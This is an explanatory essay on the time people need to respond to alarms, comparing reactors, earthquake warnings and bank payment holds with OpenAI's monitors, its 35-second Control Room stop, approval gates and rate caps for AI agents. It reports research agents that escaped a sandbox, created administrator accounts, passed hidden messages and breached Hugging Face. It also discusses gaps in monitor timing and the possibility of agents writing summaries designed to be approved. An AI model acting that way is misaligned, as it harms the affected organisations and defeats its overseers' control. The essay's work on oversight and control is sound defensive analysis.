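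Carrying out the response was also slow. OpenAI fully blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported that the related research models were shut down by 23 July. It then found one more version to shut down on 29 July. In the first hours of 20 July alone, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

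OpenAI's monitors now cover training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models can use tools, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects the people paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In June the evaluation kept running unless someone made a case for stopping it. The new rule is to pause when in doubt. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, so that an agent doesn't keep running because an engineer is asleep. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

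The British reactor rule also uses 30 minutes, but the plant stays safe during that time. An AI agent may continue to do harm, so OpenAI's 30 minutes is a deadline for the staff. OpenAI does not explain why it chose that length.

On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that staff would have known what to pause. At first the tool reported only odd requests from some internal accounts, and staff did not connect them with ExploitGym until later.

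OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed-off environment they were supposed to work in) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the responders had used their full 30 minutes, they would still have had over 29 hours left.

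The replay is encouraging about detection, but OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find. The replay also cannot show what the responders would have done with the alert, and the responders of 27 June had two weeks and let the run continue.

An incident in September is a better test because nobody knew about it beforehand. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later, while the run was still under way. Human review therefore began within 18 minutes, which is much faster than a week, but this is only one case and OpenAI is the source.

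OpenAI described the expanded system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's layers. Simple classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage to miss less. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence.

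Filtering out false alarms should help people respond faster, as it would have helped the railway signallers, but each layer of filtering also adds a delay before a person hears of the problem. OpenAI skips the first layer and starts with the reviewing model for training runs of its most advanced models and for its staff's coding agents.

The reviewing model checks this activity at the end of each turn, which is the stretch of work an agent does before it replies, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. If a turn lasts three hours, an alert about something in its first minute can come almost three hours late. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. This is much sooner than in the March system, which waited for the session to end, but the model still reviews most actions after the agent has taken them.

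### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* claims that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a research job. Every job receives an identification number, and when it requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission from Control Room. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, which avoids checking a huge number of requests individually with Control Room. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

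Before the model acts, Control Room checks only whether someone has stopped the job, not what the model is about to do. OpenAI still depends on its monitors and responders to judge the model's actions, and the table shows the total of the longest delays that OpenAI's targets would allow.

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The next check reads the agent's activity | 30 minutes |
| The system notifies staff | 30 minutes |
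| Staff try to rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes |
| Control Room stops the output | 35 seconds |
| Total | About 91 minutes |

A 91-minute response would have been fast enough to interrupt the main escalation at Hugging Face, which took most of 13 hours. It would be too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in a second, and agents have no travel time that guarantees a minimum warning, as bombers do. Eliminating the last 35 seconds would shorten the total by less than 1%. Saving those seconds matters much more when a monitor orders the stop itself, because that removes the half hour staff take to decide and probably most of the half hour it takes to notify them.

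If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request until it is working again. This is a good default for research, where stopping an experiment usually loses only time and money. In mid-November the rule already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models and was due to reach the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The same report says OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after the September incident and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

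Stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the research job may keep running without new output from the model. A program that an agent has already launched on someone else's server could presumably keep running too. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or the number of jobs it has stopped because of false alerts. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether responders will trust the alerts or tire of them.

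### Approval gates and tired reviewers

An approval gate could stop even a deletion that takes one second. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a setting called auto-review applies a gate to actions that need special permissions. A second model checks each of these actions before it takes effect, and either blocks it or prompts the user to confirm it. If the user is away, the action waits. Other actions go ahead without review.

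OpenAI had not turned on auto-review for the evaluation. In the company's preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs examined.

Sending every action to a person for review would make agents much slower. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful review takes 20 seconds, roughly as long as the signaller at Ladbroke Grove needed. One person can review 180 actions an hour, which is 30% of one agent's work or 3% of the work of ten agents. Reviewing 30% of a single agent's actions would also double the time its work takes, since the agent would wait an hour for answers for every hour it worked. The reviewer would have no time for anything else, and the delay and workload may soon push them to spend two seconds on each review instead of 20.

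*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents are already making it hard for people to oversee them. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even an attentive user may see too little to judge an action, because the reason for it lies in a long record of plans, tool calls and messages that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Experienced developers therefore take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

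Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse over time. People who hand their work to agents get less practice at it and gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes. Developers may also use approvals as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to approve. The researchers present this effect on training as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

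The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from developers who describe reviewing as tedious, and some comes from other tasks, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. The general claim is still plausible, because operators of older automated systems have also had trouble staying alert. But the paper doesn't estimate how long a proper review takes or how many requests a person can handle before accuracy falls, so designers cannot use it to set a required time the way reactor designers could use simulator trials.

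Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but point out that users rarely read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. A further objection is that well-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary. The researchers reply that nobody has built such models yet, and the July breach supports them.

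Most of the proposed remedies aim to ask people fewer and better questions. An organisation can set out which actions an agent may take freely and which need approval, and leave routine checks to software. The agent can also finish a unit of work and present all the changes together. This suits code that is not yet in use, and it would help people notice an agent that had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, as OpenAI's did. Payments and deletions take effect one at a time, so this approach does not suit them.

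Other remedies involve measuring the reviewer's work. If someone spends 40 seconds on each request in the morning and 5 seconds in the afternoon, and approves 98% both times, they have probably stopped reading. But reviewers who know they are being timed can leave each request open for longer. Planting known errors is a more direct test. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 is missing a quarter of them and may need a break or a different task. The paper warns that all this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

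### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

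Article 14 does not specify a number of seconds or minutes. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. That flexibility is sensible for a law that covers many kinds of system, but it leaves room for a company to install a stop button that nobody has time to press. The article does require approval before action in one case. When a system identifies a person remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

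Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it works with little supervision.

Article 55 of the Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models "without undue delay", again without setting a deadline in hours or days. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the July breach.

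## When a timing rule can be used for faster actions

A company that runs AI agents has few incidents of its own to learn from, so it may want to borrow a timing rule from nuclear reactors or radar warning lines. Whether the rule still works depends on what limited the speed of the harm in the original case. A bomber had to cross the sea before it could attack, and a reactor's water tank takes time to drain. The speed of a faulty agent may be limited only by its permissions and computing capacity.

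| What limits the speed of harm | Case | Warning time | Required time | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed | Bombers, 1940 | 20 to 30 minutes | Unmeasured; controllers had 8 minutes at most | Fighters stay on the ground |
| Distance and speed | Ballistic missiles | About 26 minutes | Unmeasured; the president has perhaps 2 to 7 minutes | No launch |
| Distance and speed | Airliners | 15 to 35 seconds from the order to manoeuvre | 5 seconds assumed; many pilots take longer | Both aircraft keep their course |
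| Distance and speed | Self-driving cars | Usually 10 seconds before the car begins to stop itself | 2.7 seconds on average; 25.7 for one unhurried driver | The car stops |
| Distance and speed | Earthquakes | None to about 80 seconds | About 5 seconds on average | Some trains brake automatically |
| A physical process | Reactor with a broken pipe | 27 or 69 minutes in the worked example | At least 30 minutes under the British rule | Automatic safety systems run |
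| Rules and computing capacity | Automated trading | No minimum | Minutes, if staff have to find the fault | Knight's router kept trading |
| Rules and computing capacity | AI agents | No minimum | Up to 30 minutes under OpenAI's target | Staff pause the run if in doubt |

### The argument from travel time

A travel-time bound sets a minimum warning time:

W ≥ distance at detection ÷ greatest speed

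If a threat moves twice as fast, planners can keep the same minimum lead time by detecting it twice as far away. The 1940 time budget for bombers relied on this calculation, which let planners promise a controller some minutes of warning.

A faulty program that is already running inside a company's systems has no distance to cover. Once a monitor has detected it, the harm it does before a person stops it is roughly

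harm = rate × (d + H + e)

A program that takes 100 harmful actions a minute will take 1,000 during a 10-minute response. A program ten times as fast will take 10,000, and no distant sensor can make up the difference. To keep the total at 1,000, the company would have to cut its whole response to one minute. If a person needs 5 of the 10 minutes to think, the faster program would take 5,000 harmful actions even if the alert and the stop were instant.

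The formula leaves out any harm done before detection, which may be most of it. It also assumes a steady rate, so it does not apply to a single act such as deleting a database.

The argument is sound, but physical travel is too narrow a test. A planner can promise a minimum warning time whenever a danger has to use up a known amount of something, such as distance or water, at no more than a known rate. When a reactor pipe breaks, for example, nothing has to travel far, but the designer can still promise the crew half an hour because the tank holds a known amount of water and the pumps can draw only so much a minute.

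A timing rule based on maximum speed is harder to rely on for software, because that maximum can rise quickly. An air force needs years to design and build a faster bomber, but a company can sometimes make a program ten times as fast in an afternoon by renting ten times as many computers, if the work divides up easily. The old timing rule would then be wrong by a factor of ten, and people might not notice until the next incident.

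### Earthquakes leave only seconds

An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves and slower S-waves that cause most of the shaking. Near the surface they travel at about 5.8 and 3.4 kilometres a second. A warning system detects the P-waves close to the source, takes a few seconds to analyse them, and sends an alert that travels much faster than the S-waves.

In October 2023 ShakeAlert, the warning system for the US West Coast, issued its first message 5 seconds after a magnitude 4.2 earthquake began near Isleton, California (Given and de Groot, 2023). The table uses that delay and allows another 2 seconds for the alert to reach a phone and 5 seconds for a person to react. The reaction time is an average that the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2020) takes from social science research.

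| Seconds after the earthquake begins | 50 km from the source | 150 km from the source |
|---|---|---|
| System issues the alert | 5 | 5 |
| Alert reaches a phone | 7 | 7 |
| Average person has reacted | 12 | 12 |
| S-waves arrive | 14.7 | 44.1 |
| Time left to take cover | 2.7 | 32.1 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because USGS said in 2020 that American phone networks could not yet deliver alerts in 2 or 3 seconds. About 24 kilometres from the source, the S-waves and the phone alert arrive at the same time. That fits the USGS estimate of a "blind zone" about 25 kilometres in radius, where no alert can arrive in time.

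Shaking generally weakens with distance from an earthquake, so the people who get the longest warning usually need it least. A USGS reconstruction of the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles found that a warning system would have given the severely shaken areas a late warning or none. For the Pacific Northwest, *Expected Warning Times from the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (McGuire, Smith and colleagues, 2021) estimates a few seconds of warning before strong shaking in most earthquakes, and 50 to 80 seconds only for people far from the epicentre of a very large offshore earthquake.

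Waiting for a more certain warning makes the problem worse. USGS researchers point out in another study that small and large earthquakes begin in similar ways, so a system that alerts people only to very strong shaking has to wait while the earthquake grows. A system that alerts early will sometimes overestimate the magnitude. ShakeAlert's first message about the Isleton earthquake put its magnitude at 5.7 instead of 4.2, which would mean about 30 times the ground motion.

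Japanese railways stop trains automatically in an earthquake, without waiting for a person to act. On 11 March 2011 a seismograph on the coast detected the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake. The system cut the power to the line, and the emergency brakes came on about 3 seconds later. Tremors strong enough to require a halt reached the area around Sendai 12 to 15 seconds after the detection, according to JR East (2011), which runs the bullet trains there. The Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters* reports that two trains in the affected section were running at about 270 kilometres an hour and were braking about 10 seconds before those tremors arrived.

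No bullet train in passenger service derailed, and JR East credits the warning, but 10 seconds of braking cannot fully explain the outcome. At 270 kilometres an hour, a train covers 75 metres a second. If it loses 1 metre a second of speed every second, it slows only to 234 kilometres an hour in 10 seconds and takes 75 seconds to stop. The trains probably benefited because the strongest tremors came more than a minute later. A driver who took 10 seconds to respond to an alarm would have lost all 10 seconds of early braking.

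Automatic braking has not always prevented a derailment. In 2004 an earthquake struck almost directly beneath a bullet train in Niigata. The alarm went off one second after a sensor detected the P-waves, and severe shaking reached the train less than 3 seconds after that, according to *Earthquake Early Warning and Derailment of Shinkansen Train* (2005). The train derailed, but the paper argues that the alarm still reduced the chance that it would keep running over damaged track or be hit by an oncoming train. In March 2022, 16 of the 17 cars of another bullet train derailed. An investigator thought this happened just before or after the train stopped, according to The Nation's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake's 2nd jolt*, so the brakes had probably removed most of the danger by then.

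Japan has gained time for undersea earthquakes in the same way as the radar planners. The Japan Times (2017) reported that three railway companies had agreed that year to use seafloor sensors that could trigger the brakes 10 to 30 seconds sooner. When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck the following year, Scientific American reported that the seafloor network raised the alarm 20 seconds before the nearest seismometer on land. A gain of this size makes sense because P-waves take about 17 seconds to travel 100 kilometres.

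Faster equipment saves much less time. JR East planned to cut the average time between detection and braking from 3.9 seconds to 1.3, according to *New system to improve bullet train quake emergency braking time*. But when an earthquake starts directly under the line, distance provides no extra warning, and those 2.6 seconds may be the only ones available. Central Japan Railway expects its next trains, due in July 2029, to reduce the time to about a tenth of what it is now (*JR Tokai to Introduce 1st Autonomous Shinkansen Train*).

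A travel-time bound therefore guarantees a minimum warning, but the minimum may be far too short for a person.

### Software harm can take hours

Software can take hours to cause harm, even though no travel time sets a minimum. The main escalation in the Hugging Face breach, for example, took most of 13 hours. Three kinds of limit can slow a program.

- **The number of steps.** An intruder has to find a weakness, try something, read the result and try again. Many of these steps depend on the one before.
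- **Computing and network capacity.** Copying a terabyte of data over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours.
- **Other people's responses.** A fraudster's program can write a message in a second, but the victim may not read it until the evening.

A monitoring team can use those hours, but it can't count on having them next time. Transferring the same terabyte at 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. Several agents can test different weaknesses at once, and a more capable agent may need fewer attempts.

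The time an attacking program spends waiting for people is harder to shorten than the time it spends working. Suppose an attack takes 10 hours, with 9 hours of work by the program and 1 hour of waiting for someone's reply. A program ten times as fast does its work in 54 minutes, so the whole attack takes 1 hour 54 minutes, which is a little over five times as fast. But an attacker who can write to a thousand people at once needs only one quick reply, and some organisations now use software to answer messages.

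A company could reasonably use the July breach to set a response target for similar agents. It should treat the 13 hours as one observation of how fast those agents were on one network, and measure again whenever it changes the model, the number of agents or their permissions.

### Parts of a rule that can be reused

The number of minutes is usually the least useful part of an older rule. If a company copied the reactor rule's 30 minutes but had nothing to keep its own system safe in the meantime, it would delay action without the protection that makes the delay safe in a reactor.

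The time budget also applies to faster actions, but each system needs its own figures. For software with no minimum warning time, the designer can calculate the budget by dividing the tolerable harm by the rate at which harm accumulates. A trading firm, for example, can divide the loss it can tolerate by the rate at which it is losing money.

Choosing a default in advance is also useful for faster actions, and it matters more as the warning gets shorter. A person who responds 5 minutes late may still do some good in a 30-minute emergency, but an earthquake would be over by then.

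Designers can use drills to check whether their estimated times are right. Suppose a company runs five unannounced drills, and its staff take 6, 8, 9, 12 and 25 minutes to stop the program. If the program takes 100 harmful actions a minute, it would take 900 in the median drill and 2,500 in the slowest. The company can probably fix the cause of the slowest response, such as an engineer not having the right password. Practice can also shorten response times. McGuire and colleagues want short alerts that tell people what to do, together with extensive public education, because someone who has to work out what an earthquake alert means loses most of the warning time.

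### Holding a suspicious payment

When harm would happen too fast for a person to respond, the designer can sometimes slow it down. British banks have done this for a common fraud in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The bank's computers could carry out the order almost immediately, but the customer may need days to realise that the recipient is a fraudster.

Since 30 October 2024, the customer's bank may hold such a payment while it investigates. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets the bank wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The usual limit is the end of the next business day. Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm, describes the three extra business days as 72 hours, which is correct only if no weekend or holiday intervenes.

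| Bank receives the order on | Usual deadline | Latest deadline with a hold | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | End of Tuesday | End of Friday | 72 hours |
| Thursday | End of Friday | End of the following Wednesday | 120 hours |

The bank may hold a payment only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. By the same deadline, it must tell the customer about the delay, explain the reasons and ask for any information it needs, unless telling them would be unlawful. The hold may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. The rule covers payments in sterling within the United Kingdom, but not those that the recipient initiates, such as most card payments.

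As well as looking for evidence, a bank can use the extra days to talk the customer out of paying by another route. Some victims trust the fraudster so much that if their bank simply refused the payment, they would send it through another bank. Firms raised this problem during the consultation on the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the financial regulator's advice on using the rule. The final guidance confirms that banks may use the time this way.

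Holding payments delays some honest customers. If one in five held payments were fraudulent, the bank would delay four honest payments for every fraud it caught. The FCA therefore warns banks that an unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but is not necessarily suspicious. A bank that holds a payment must cover any interest and charges the customer incurs as a result, such as a late fee on a credit card, even if the payment never goes ahead. It does not have to compensate the customer for a missed investment.

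Delays can also confuse sellers. When a customer pays through an app that instructs their bank, the seller may see no money, assume the customer has cancelled and withhold the goods. The payment may then arrive days later. Firms that run these apps complained that they could not cancel a held payment and might have to wait four days to learn what had happened to it. The FCA did not require banks to notify these firms, but said it would consider the problem in its wider policy.

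Some firms also asked what to do if the four days ran out while they were still suspicious but had found no more evidence. The FCA replied that a hold does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The bank must therefore still decide whether to pay or refuse, and the extra time helps only if someone uses it to investigate.

### Caps, reversals and automatic stops

A delay suits payments because most of them can wait. An AI agent that had to wait four days between commands would be useless, so its operators need other ways to get enough time to act on alerts.

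One way to use a timing rule for faster actions is to cap their rate. If software limits an agent to 100 file changes a minute, the agent can make at most 1,000 in the 10 minutes an operator takes to respond, however fast the model becomes. The cap has to cover all the agents together, since ten agents with separate limits of 100 could still make 1,000 changes a minute. It also slows legitimate work. A job of 20,000 changes that would take 20 minutes at full speed takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

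A cap on the total amount also protects against slow responders. Suppose an agent has to stop after every 200 changes until a person has reviewed them. It would stop after 12 seconds at 1,000 changes a minute and after just over a second at 10,000, but either way it would have made only 200 changes. The same 20,000-change job would then need about 100 reviews, and the reviewer would probably lose patience long before the end. A designer might set a low cap for deletions and a much higher one for edits to a draft.

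Both caps are weaker than a physical limit, such as a bomber's distance from London, because an agent with administrator access may be able to change them. The software that enforces them therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot access.

Designers can also make actions reversible. If "delete" moves a file to a store that keeps it for 30 days, the person has 30 days to notice a mistake, though this requires extra storage. This works for files and settings, but not for disclosures. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, the company can change the password, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked medical record.

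When harm builds up too fast for a person to respond in time, the system can stop first and let a person review the case afterwards, as the Japanese trains do. The person's required time then drops out of the harm formula, so even an hour-long review adds no harm. At 1,000 harmful actions a minute, an automatic stop that takes 6 seconds from detection allows about 100 harmful actions, compared with 10,000 during a 10-minute human response.

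This works only if stopping is safe and false alarms are tolerable. With ten false stops a day, each followed by a 10-minute review, an agent would lose 100 minutes of work. An airliner in flight cannot stop. Even a train may not slow down soon enough, since USGS reports that a BART train in San Francisco takes about 10 seconds to slow from 70 to 40 miles an hour.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people should be able to intervene temporarily and then let the automation resume. For example, a driver might pause an automatic parking system while small children walk past. A person can also take over the controls for a while or temporarily change one of the system's thresholds.

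A monitoring system could do something similar by cutting a suspicious agent from 100 actions a minute to 5 while a person investigates. If the alarm was real, the agent could take 50 more harmful actions during a 10-minute investigation, instead of 1,000. If it was false, the agent would lose less than 10 minutes of work. But 50 disclosures of private records could still be a disaster, so an agent with access to such records should stop completely.
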